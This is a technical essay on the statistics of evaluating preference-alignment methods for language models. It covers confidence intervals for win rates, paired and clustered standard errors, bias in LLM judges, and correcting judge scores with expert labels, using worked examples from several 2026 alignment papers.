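Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, present COALA, a low-compute method that trains a small network on top of an unchanged language model. They asked 107 volunteers, who were deep-learning students and technology workers, to answer 25 multiple-choice questions on each of two tasks. In one task, volunteers saw a question such as "What is a sonata?" and picked the most helpful of four answers. In the other, they picked the most positive of four film reviews. The options came from four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one each trained with COALA, DPO, ORPO (a relative of DPO) and SFT alone. The table gives each version's share of the votes and its 95% interval.

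| Task | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational answers | 39.1% ± 9.2 | 28.8% ± 8.6 | 15.5% ± 6.8 | 16.6% ± 7.1 |
| Film reviews | 42.7% ± 9.4 | 24.8% ± 8.2 | 20.1% ± 7.6 | 12.4% ± 6.2 |

Feng and Pilanci point out that on educational answers the bottom of COALA's interval (29.9%) is above the top of the intervals for ORPO and SFT. They conclude that COALA's win rates are statistically distinct from those of the baselines. But the interval for DPO, the closest baseline, reaches 37.4% and overlaps COALA's. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie, so testing COALA's lead over DPO requires the standard error of the difference between their win rates.

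The two shares are negatively correlated, because every vote for COALA is a vote that DPO didn't get. To allow for this, score each vote 1 if it goes to COALA, −1 if it goes to DPO and 0 otherwise. The average score is the lead, p₁ − p₂. The average squared score is p₁ + p₂, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of one vote. For n votes,

$$\text{Var}(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) = \frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}$$

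On educational answers, COALA leads DPO by 10.3 points (shares of 0.391 and 0.288, n = 107), with a standard error of 7.9 points. Treating the shares as independent would understate the standard error at 6.4. The lead is therefore 1.3 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −5 to 26 points. On film reviews the lead is 17.9 points, or 2.3 standard errors. At the paper's sample size, COALA beat DPO on film reviews but not clearly on educational answers. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, the Llama models trained on the same educational data were almost level, with 38.2% for COALA and 38.5% for DPO.

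### Picking the best of three

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, used preference labels to write instructions instead of training a model. A language model called the proposer reads 20 preference pairs and lists rules that would explain the choices. The system turns these rules into 150 to 300 words of standing instructions for an unchanged model. The baseline was the same model after DPO training on about 1,000 pairs.

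They compared the instructed model with the DPO model on held-out instructions from seven datasets. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged each pair of answers three times with the order varied, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives the instructed model's win rate with Wilson intervals, which suit small samples.

| Dataset | Judgements | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 100 | 83% | 74% to 89% |
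| Code correctness | 100 | 82% | 73% to 88% |
| Factual humility | 44 | 80% | 65% to 89% |
| Mathematics | 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| Code security | 100 | 73% | 64% to 81% |
| Psychotherapy | 31 to 37 | 71% | 53% to 84% |
| General helpfulness | 100 | 58% | 48% to 67% |

Krishnan and colleagues write that five of the six datasets with 100 instructions have intervals above 50%. Their table lists only five datasets of that size, and four of those have intervals that exclude 50%. With the two smaller datasets included, six of seven do. The psychotherapy result is the weakest of the six because the judge gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the pairs. Its interval treats the pairs with usable verdicts as a random sample, but they may differ from the others.

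These intervals also don't account for how the researchers chose the proposer. They tried three and reported whichever did best on each dataset. On Stack Exchange, for example, the three scored 83%, 75% and 70%. The reported win rates average 75%, while any one proposer used throughout would average 69% to 71%. If the three were equally good and their results independent, picking the best would inflate a win rate on 100 instructions by nearly four points on average. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this selection. It probably affects the size of the gain more than its direction, since every proposer scored above 50% on every dataset.

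The choice of judge also rested on very little evidence. GPT-5.5 was rejected because it matched the existing preference label on only 10 of 20 mathematics pairs, while GLM-5.1 matched 14. But on 20 pairs about factual humility, GPT-5.5 matched 16 and GLM-5.1 only 12. Random guessing would match at least 12 of 20 about a quarter of the time. Across all four sets of test pairs, each judge matched 82 of 120 labels.

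GLM-5.1 matched 65% of the labels on Stack Exchange pairs. If the other 35% were random errors, the formula for flipped labels implies that no model could score above 65%, even if its answers were always better, but the reported win rate is 83%. Perhaps the test pairs were easier to judge than the calibration pairs, or the calibration labels were unreliable. The judge may also have a consistent preference for the style of answers written under detailed instructions, and an interval based on sampling error would not account for that bias.

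### Two averages of the same results

*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives models an extra reward for their reasoning. Before training, GPT-4o compares the preferred and rejected answers to each question and writes a checklist of what a good answer should consider. During reinforcement learning, another model scores how well the trained model's written reasoning covers the checklist.

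They trained five models with and without this reward and had GPT-4.1 compare the answers directly, with ties allowed. The test used 480 prompts, 80 from the Vicuna Eval benchmark and 200 from each of two others. The reported gain is the percentage of prompts won minus the percentage lost. The larger Llama model won 44.4% of the 480 prompts and lost 37.3%, a gain of 7.1 points. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate was only 53.5%.

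The main results average the gains from the three benchmarks equally, so a Vicuna prompt counts two and a half times as much as a prompt from either of the other two. For the confidence intervals, Liu and colleagues instead pooled all the prompts with equal weight and used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the prompts and recalculates the gain. The pooled gains below are calculated from their benchmark results.

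| Model | Average of benchmarks | Pooled gain | 95% interval for pooled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 | 7.9 | 0.2 to 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 1.9 to 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 8.8 | 0.6 to 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 7.1 | −0.6 to 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 7.8 | 6.3 | −1.5 to 14.6 |

The intervals for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek include zero, as Liu and colleagues report in their supplement. The formula for the COALA vote also works here if wins and losses are treated as the two shares and ties as votes for neither. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gives an interval of −1.0 to 15.1, close to the bootstrap interval.

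The five results together are stronger evidence than any one alone. If the reward had no effect and the results were independent, all five gains would be positive only 1 time in 32. The real chance is higher because the models shared prompts, a judge and a training recipe. The new reward again scored higher for every model when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged responses to the 80 Vicuna prompts, which makes a quirk of GPT-4.1 a less likely explanation for the gains.

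### AlpacaEval and length control

AlpacaEval 2 has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. The simplest version, which Krishnan and colleagues used, fits a logistic regression to the verdicts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{length}$$

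The length-controlled win rate is σ(β₀), the predicted win rate when the two answers are equally long. In the study, controlling for length changed the win rates against DPO by at most four points.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used AlpacaEval to test direct Nash optimisation, which repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a stronger teacher model scores them along with its own answer, and the model trains with DPO on pairs whose scores differ widely. GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and one of the opponents. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's raw win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 35.5% to 48.3%, and its length-controlled win rate from 31.7% to 45.3%.

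The software reported standard errors of up to 1.9 points for the raw win rates but only up to 0.26 points for the length-controlled ones. Getting a sampling error as small as 0.26 points near a win rate of 50% would take about 37,000 prompts. Tsai and colleagues explain that the smaller figure reflects only how well the regression fits, and they don't use it to compare models. To get a sampling error, they would have to repeat the regression on many resampled sets of prompts.

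Liu and colleagues report that their method had the best result on every AlpacaEval measure for all five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method's length-controlled win rate was 16.87%, against 16.85% for the same training without the new reward. Without a sampling error, it is easy to read too much into a difference of 0.02 percentage points.

Length control can also change which parts of a method seem to matter. When Tsai and colleagues left out the teacher's answers, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o fell by 6.9 points, but the raw rate fell by only 0.9. Length control is least reliable when answer lengths differ greatly. The average answer from their Mistral model grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506, so the data probably contain too few pairs of similar length to predict its win rate at equal length well.

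None of these errors accounts for GPT-4o's possible bias toward answers that resemble its own. Tsai and colleagues warn that this bias may explain part of the gain. When a larger Llama model did the scoring during training, the length-controlled gain was 8.4 points instead of 13.6, but the larger Llama's scores may have been less useful for training, and GPT-4o was still the judge.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

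Krishnan et al. and Liu et al. each had the judge compare their two models' answers directly. Tsai et al. instead compared each model with GPT-4o and subtracted one win rate from the other. They treated the two rates as independent and acknowledge that they have not done the paired analysis that shared prompts call for.

Suppose x is one model's score on a prompt, 1 for a win over GPT-4o and 0 for a loss, and y is the other model's score on the same prompt. The standard error of the difference between their win rates is

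$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2\rho\,s_x s_y}{n}}$$

where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the scores and ρ is the correlation between them across prompts. In the COALA vote the correlation was negative, so the last term made the error larger. Here it is probably positive, because GPT-4o will answer some prompts so well that both models lose and others so badly that both win.

Near a win rate of 50%, the standard deviation of each model's scores is about 0.5. With 805 prompts and no correlation between the two models' scores, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1.8 points. Doubling the number of prompts would have the same effect, but a paired analysis needs no new judgements. The experimenter subtracts the two scores prompt by prompt, takes the standard deviation of those differences and divides it by √n. Miller recommended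 this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for any two models that answer the same questions.

Pairing matters most for modest differences. Between the second and third rounds of training, the raw win rate of Tsai and colleagues' Llama model rose by 3.6 points, which is about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 2.1 standard errors, enough to be significant. Tsai and colleagues don't report the correlation, so the result remains uncertain. Their claim about a larger model is better supported, because the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.3 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B against GPT-4o, a lead of 3.4 standard errors even without pairing.

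### Several labels for each prompt

Miller also recommended clustered standard errors for questions in related groups, such as DROP's questions about a shared passage. Labels on the same prompt are related in a similar way. If one summary is plainly better, most labellers will choose it, so the fifth label adds less information than the first.

Suppose m people label each of k prompts, and any two labels on the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of a prompt's total then includes a covariance for every pair of labels, which multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The labels are therefore worth

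$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five labels on each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so the 500 labels are worth about 227. The standard error near 50% is 3.3 points, not the 2.2 that an analyst would get by treating all 500 as independent. If the same 500 labels covered 500 prompts, the error really would be 2.2 points. However many people label the same 100 prompts, their labels can never be worth more than 100/0.3, or about 333 independent ones.

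The COALA study has this structure too. For each task, its 107 volunteers each answered 25 questions, making 2,675 choices, but Feng and Pilanci calculated the intervals with n = 107, as if each person had answered only one. For a new group of people and the same 25 questions, the true error is probably smaller than the one they calculated. For new questions, the sample is only 25 questions, and COALA's lead over DPO varied greatly between them.

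Feng and Pilanci report the votes for seven of the educational questions. DPO led by 8.5 points on "What is the most valuable work of art?", while COALA led by 55 on a question about surrealism. COALA's lead averaged about 31 points across the seven. If its overall lead of 10.3 points is the average over all 25 questions, its lead on the other 18 averaged about two points.

These figures suggest that the lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 25 points. With 25 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so the overall lead is roughly two standard errors. This estimate is rough because it uses only a few published questions, but Feng and Pilanci could use all the votes to calculate the error for new people and new questions together.

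### What a new training run would change

An interval based on prompts or voters applies only to the models that the researchers trained. A developer who adopts the method will train a different model, which may be better or worse because of random choices such as the order of the training examples. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they say that the variation between runs is unknown and treat differences of a few points as suggestive.

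Their results suggest that the variation could be large. In the main experiment, the full method reached a raw win rate of 48.3% against GPT-4o. In separate experiments with the same base model, teacher and number of rounds, it reached 41.8%. The two configurations were not identical, so the 6.5-point gap may not be due entirely to chance, but it is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between two independent evaluations.

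Krishnan and colleagues' method has no training run, but its results depend on which preference pairs the proposer reads. In a preliminary test on the factual-humility data, with a different judge, instructions based on 20 pairs beat DPO 93% of the time. The win rate was 27% with 30 pairs and 75% with 40. Ten more pairs should not make instructions so much worse, so another sample of 20 might have given a very different result. The interval of 65% to 89% in their main results applies to one set of instructions.

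Feng and Pilanci measured the variation between runs by running every combination of method, model and dataset three times. They reported standard deviations of 0.08 to 2.87 points for the AlpacaEval win rates. The table gives the raw win rates for two of the models trained on the educational data.

| Method | Mistral 7B, mean and standard deviation | Llama 3.1 8B, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
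| COALA | 23.82 ± 1.38 | 38.20 ± 0.11 |
| DPO | 22.45 ± 1.50 | 38.53 ± 0.47 |
| ORPO | 14.67 ± 2.87 | 20.58 ± 0.68 |
| SFT | 10.30 ± 1.03 | 10.75 ± 0.39 |

COALA's runs on Llama differed very little. One prompt out of 805 is worth 0.12 points, so the three runs may have differed by only a prompt or two. Such small differences are plausible because COALA keeps the language model frozen and solves a problem designed to have no misleading local optima. But the standard deviation of 0.11 doesn't include the error from the choice of prompts, which is about 1.7 points for a win rate of 38.2% on 805 prompts. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the measured value.

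To compare two training methods, a developer needs to combine the error from prompts with the error from runs. Suppose each method's win rate varies between runs by 1.5 points, as DPO's did on Mistral, and the developer trains one model with each. The difference between the two models then varies by about 2.1 points between pairs of runs. Combined with a paired sampling error of 1.8 points on 805 prompts, the total error is about 2.8 points. Three runs of each method would reduce the total error to about 2.1 points. With a single run of each, it would not fall below 2.1 points however many prompts the developer used.

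## Statistical methods for small samples and biased judges

Suppose readers prefer a new model's summary on 18 of 25 documents, a win rate of 72%. The simple interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 54% to 90%. The Wilson interval, which Krishnan and colleagues used for their small datasets, runs from 52% to 86%. Both intervals lie above 50%, so they lead to the same conclusion here, but the simple interval can be badly wrong in other small samples.

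### Intervals for a few dozen documents

The standard error of a win rate depends on the true win rate, which nobody knows. The simple interval uses the observed rate in its place. The Wilson interval includes every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at p:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 25 documents, the standard error is 10 percentage points if the true rate is 52% and 7 points if it is 86%. The Wilson interval therefore extends further below the observed rate of 72% than above it. The simple interval includes a true rate of 89%, even though the observed rate would then be 2.7 standard errors below the true rate.

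The choice of confidence interval matters most for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in checks of faithfulness. If checkers find no errors in 25 summaries, the simple standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%. If 96% of a model's summaries are faithful, a sample of 25 would contain no errors 36% of the time, and the simple interval would then exclude the true rate.

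In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the simple interval for fewer than a few hundred items. That interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. They simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, while coverage for Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% at every size. They give no exact size at which the simple interval becomes safe, because that depends on the data. They argue that there is little reason to risk using it when better intervals are just as easy to calculate.

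Arawjo (2026) ran a larger set of simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true rate for yes-or-no scores.

| Items | Simple interval | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
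| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

These averages include true rates as extreme as 2% and 98%, where the simple interval does worst. On samples from real benchmark results, the simple interval contained the true rate 85% of the time with 15 items and 95% with 100. For a win rate close to 50%, it is usually adequate even with 25 documents.

The bootstrap does no better because it only resamples results the experimenter already has. If all 25 summaries passed, every resample also has 25 passes, and the interval again has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, although one smoothed version still worked well on graded scores. The warning doesn't apply to the bootstrap intervals that Liu, Guo and colleagues calculated from 480 prompts.

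For two models tested on the same documents with yes-or-no scores, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one document to each of the two kinds of disagreement before applying the usual paired formula. Suppose two models each summarise 30 documents, and only the first model's summary is faithful on four of them, while the models are equal on the other 26. The usual formula puts the first model's lead between 1 and 25 points, which looks significant. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −2 to 27. It is more sensible because if two equally faithful models differed on four documents, one of them would do better on all four one time in eight.

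The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this minimum as only loosely based on the simulations, and a study just above it can still show very little. With 15 documents, a model has to win 12 before the Wilson interval excludes 50%. In one demonstration with eight prompts and 20 test items, the highest-scoring prompt was an inferior one 43% of the time. The recommended intervals rarely distinguished between any of the prompts with 20 items, but with 80 they ruled out the worst one 97% of the time.

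### Where the two papers disagree

A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which describes beliefs about the true rate before seeing the results, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 18 wins and 7 losses, the updated beliefs follow a Beta(19, 8) distribution. Its middle 95% runs from 52% to 86%, which matches the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage point. The probability that the true win rate is above half is 98.6%, though this figure depends on the prior. Ordinary confidence intervals don't give this kind of probability, but many people read them as if they did.

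Both papers find that Wilson and Bayesian intervals work well for a single rate. They disagree about how to compare two models tested on the same items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates the correlation between the models' results. Arawjo tested that method against the Bonett-Price interval and preferred Bonett-Price.

| | Bonett-Price | Paired Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
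| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Coverage in the worst setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences detected | 20.4% | 24.4% |

Both methods kept false positives well below 5%, and the Bayesian method found more of the real differences, so a developer could reasonably choose either for a few dozen documents. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is likely because it draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and weights them by fit, and very few guesses fit a large sample well. The disagreement is about this Bayesian method in particular, since evalstats itself uses a Bayesian interval for paired ratings on a five-point scale.

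### When a judge favours one model

None of these intervals corrects for a judge's systematic mistakes. Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier, for example, accepted far more summaries than human raters did.

Researchers usually justify using a language-model judge by reporting its agreement with people on a small sample, then run ordinary significance tests on all of its scores. Arawjo simulated this practice using judges with various biases and outputs of equal quality. For scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when a standard measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call almost perfect. The false-positive rate fell to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81.

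Random error lowers agreement but also makes bias harder to detect. Suppose two models write equally good summaries, and human quality scores have a standard deviation of 1. A judge adds 0.3 to every score for one model, perhaps because that model's summaries are longer, and the judge's scores also contain random error. The table shows the results for 200 summaries from each model, all of different documents.

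| Standard deviation of the judge's random error | Correlation with human scores | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 38% |
| 3.0 | 0.32 | 16% |

The most accurate judge is the most likely to produce a false finding, because its scores have little random error to hide the bias of 0.3. The bias barely affects agreement; if it were the only error, the correlation would still be 0.99. With 800 summaries from each model, the first judge's scores would show a false winner almost every time.

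If the judge had added 0.3 to both models' scores, the comparison would have been fair. The problem arises only when the judge's bias differs between the models, and agreement calculated over all the summaries together does not reveal that difference. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because the simulated false positive rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to include.

Bias in real judges can produce a significant difference that human raters' scores do not show. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and averaged the scores of six language models. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' agreement with trained raters was 0.66 after correction for chance. The models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays showed none (p = 0.47). The models had scored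 one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low.

After a correction based on the 120 human-scored essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). In 300 repetitions with different essays chosen for human scoring, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, as expected when there is almost no real difference. But Arawjo had picked these topics because the raters scored them almost equally. In the published example, the correction hardly reduced the largest difference and mainly added uncertainty, so the corrected test might well have missed a real difference of the same size.

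Bias can also hide an improvement. In a second demonstration, with invented data, a change to a model's instructions made its writing plainer and raised its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The writing also became shorter, and the judge's bias toward longer writing cancelled the gain in its scores, so a developer who relied on the judge would have abandoned a useful change. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate of the improvement was 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3.

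### Correcting the judge with expert labels

The correction in both demonstrations is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many cheap machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. The method for averages is a long-established one in survey statistics. If f is the judge's score and Y is the expert's, the estimate is

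$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

The first term is the judge's average score over N summaries without expert labels. The second is the average correction over n other summaries that have both judge scores and expert labels.

Suppose the judge calls 90% of 500 summaries faithful. On another 50, it accepts 45 and experts accept 40. They disagree on seven: the judge accepts six that the experts reject, and rejects one that they accept. The average correction is (1 − 6)/50, or −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 80%. Its 95% margin of error is

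$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{50} + \frac{0.09}{500}} \approx 0.103$$

The variance of the corrections is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average correction, 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. The variance of the judge's scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The corrected estimate is 80%, plus or minus about 10 points. Treating the judge's 500 verdicts as correct would give 90%, plus or minus 2.6 points, an interval that excludes the corrected estimate.

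Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 expert-labelled summaries. With a million judge labels instead of 500, the margin of error would still be 10 points. With the 50 expert labels alone, it would be about 11, so the judge labels reduce it very little, even though the judge agreed with the experts on 86% of summaries.

A refinement multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ in both terms of the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as expert labels alone. With the best weight, the n expert labels are worth

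$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{n+N}\right)}$$

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the best weight is about 0.6, so the 50 labels are worth about 65. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each expert label worth about one and a half when judge labels are plentiful. Here ρ² is only 0.25.

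The experimenter must also estimate the weight from the expert labels, and the estimate is unreliable with only 15 to 50 of them. The evalstats package therefore adjusts the weight and widens the interval to allow for the extra uncertainty. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each model.

Perfect agreement causes the same problem as a perfect score. If the judge matched the experts on all 50 summaries, the estimated correction would be zero with no uncertainty, and the margin would fall to 2.6 points. But a judge that errs on 3% of summaries would match the experts on all 50 more than a fifth of the time. As a safeguard, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items, one for each direction in which the judge can be wrong. This raises the margin to about 6 points.

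### When the correction fails

The method treats the expert labels as the truth. Suppose 70% of the summaries are faithful, but the experts miss a third of the unfaithful ones and so label 80% faithful. The corrected estimate will then approach 80% as the sample grows. This could happen in practice, since Subbiah and colleagues' sentence annotators missed an even larger share. If the judge misses the same errors as the experts, their labels will agree closely and the correction will be small, which could wrongly suggest that the estimate is accurate.

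In their basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that both sets of items come from the same population. Suppose half of the 500 summaries are of short posts and half are of long reports, and the judge overstates faithfulness by 4 points for the short posts and 16 points for the long reports. If experts checked only the summaries of short posts, to save time, the estimate would fall from 90% to 86%, when it should fall to 80%. Sending experts only the summaries that look suspicious causes a similar error in the other direction. The experimenter should randomly choose which summaries the experts check.

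In Arawjo's simulations of non-random labelling, several tests of paired scores kept false positives near 5% on average, but tests of separate groups did worse. Pairing is therefore a sensible precaution, though it can't correct for a sample that leaves out long reports. The evalstats package checks whether the labelled items look unusual, but only warns about differences it can measure.

The judge must also be independent of the expert sample. If a developer reads the experts' answers and rewrites the judge's instructions to match them, the judge will make fewer mistakes on those 50 summaries than on the other 500, and the correction will be too small. The developer needs a separate set of documents to improve the instructions. A correction measured on one model's summaries may not suit another model's, because the judge may favour one model's style.

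### Correcting preferences from automatic metrics

The same problem arises when an automatic metric is used to choose between two summaries. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, using Fabbri and colleagues' news summaries. For each pair of systems, they had 100 expert comparisons and 11,000 from each of seven metrics. They tested whether the metrics' comparisons led to the same conclusion as the experts' about which system was significantly better at selecting relevant content.

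| Verdict from the metric | Average share of system pairs |
|---|---|
| Same as the experts | 55% |
| A winner where experts found no significant difference | 23% |
| The opposite winner | 19% |
| No difference where experts found a winner | 3% |

With 11,000 comparisons, the margin of error is less than a percentage point, so even a slight bias in a metric produces a statistically significant winner. Deriu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 23% may be real differences that 100 expert comparisons were too few to detect. The small number of expert comparisons is a less plausible explanation for the reversed verdicts.

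Their correction estimates how often the metric makes each kind of mistake. Leaving out ties, the formula for one-sided labelling errors shows how to recover the true win rate p from the metric's win rate q and its rates of error for (a) and against (b) the new system:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose a metric prefers the new system in 62% of comparisons. Suppose also that it picks the new system in 40% of the comparisons where experts prefer the old one (a), and the old system in 20% of those where experts prefer the new one (b). The new system's corrected win rate is (0.62 − a)/(1 − a − b) = 0.22/0.40, or 55%. If a were 45%, the corrected rate would be 49% and the old system would be ahead. When a is estimated from 50 comparisons in which experts preferred the old system, its standard error is about 7 points, so we couldn't tell which system was better.

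Deriu and colleagues build this uncertainty into a Bayesian model, which also allows for ties. The model covers many plausible combinations of error rates and true win rates instead of fixing the error rates. A system wins only if it is ahead in more than 97.5% of these combinations. The experimenter collects expert comparisons in batches and stops collecting them for a pair of systems once that pair has a clear winner.

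This procedure agreed with the full expert evaluation on 90% to 93% of system pairs, depending on the metric, and never picked the opposite winner. It used 39% to 42% of the expert comparisons. However, the same procedure without any metric used only 43% and agreed on 96% of pairs, so most of the reduction came from stopping early. Stopping early also raises the risk of declaring a false winner, because each check after a batch is another chance for a random difference to look like a real one.

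The model also assumes that a metric's error rates are the same for easy and hard documents, and it treats expert ratings as correct. Ties are another difficulty. If a system wins 2% of comparisons, loses 1% and ties the rest, a large enough study will show that it is better, although readers would rarely notice a difference. Ties matter when comparing faithfulness because experts will often find both summaries fully accurate.

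### Steps for a study of faithfulness and preference

To check whether a new summariser is both faithful and well liked, a developer can combine Arawjo's advice on judges with the earlier methods for collecting and analysing labels.

1. Decide what lead in win rate would be worth having and what loss of faithfulness would be unacceptable. Use the power calculation to set the number of documents for each.
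2. Draw the documents at random from the kind that the model will summarise in use. Have both models summarise every document, and record which documents are related so that the analysis can allow for clusters.
3. Write and test the judge's instructions on other documents, then fix both the instructions and the version of the judge.
4. Choose a random subset of the documents for expert checking. Experts check both summaries of each document, sentence by sentence, without knowing which model wrote them. Planted errors show how many mistakes the experts miss.
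5. Ask a different group of people which summary they prefer for every document, with the order of the summaries varied at random. Don't show them the faithfulness labels.
6. For each document, subtract the old model's faithfulness score from the new model's. Do this for the judge's scores and the experts' scores, then apply the correction to the differences. If ρ² is below about 0.2, discard the judge's scores and use the expert labels alone.
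7. Report the win rate with a Wilson interval and the difference in faithfulness with its own interval. Where experts found only one of the two summaries faithful, also report how often people preferred it.

The budget for experts will probably limit such a study. Suppose it covers 400 documents and experts check 100 of them. The margin of error for the win rate is about 5 points. The margin for the difference in faithfulness is about 10 points if the judge performs as it did in the example, experts accept 80% of each model's summaries, and the two models' errors are unrelated. The new model could win clearly on preference while a 5-point loss of faithfulness went undetected. Even if experts checked all 400 documents, the margin for the difference in faithfulness would be 5.5 points.
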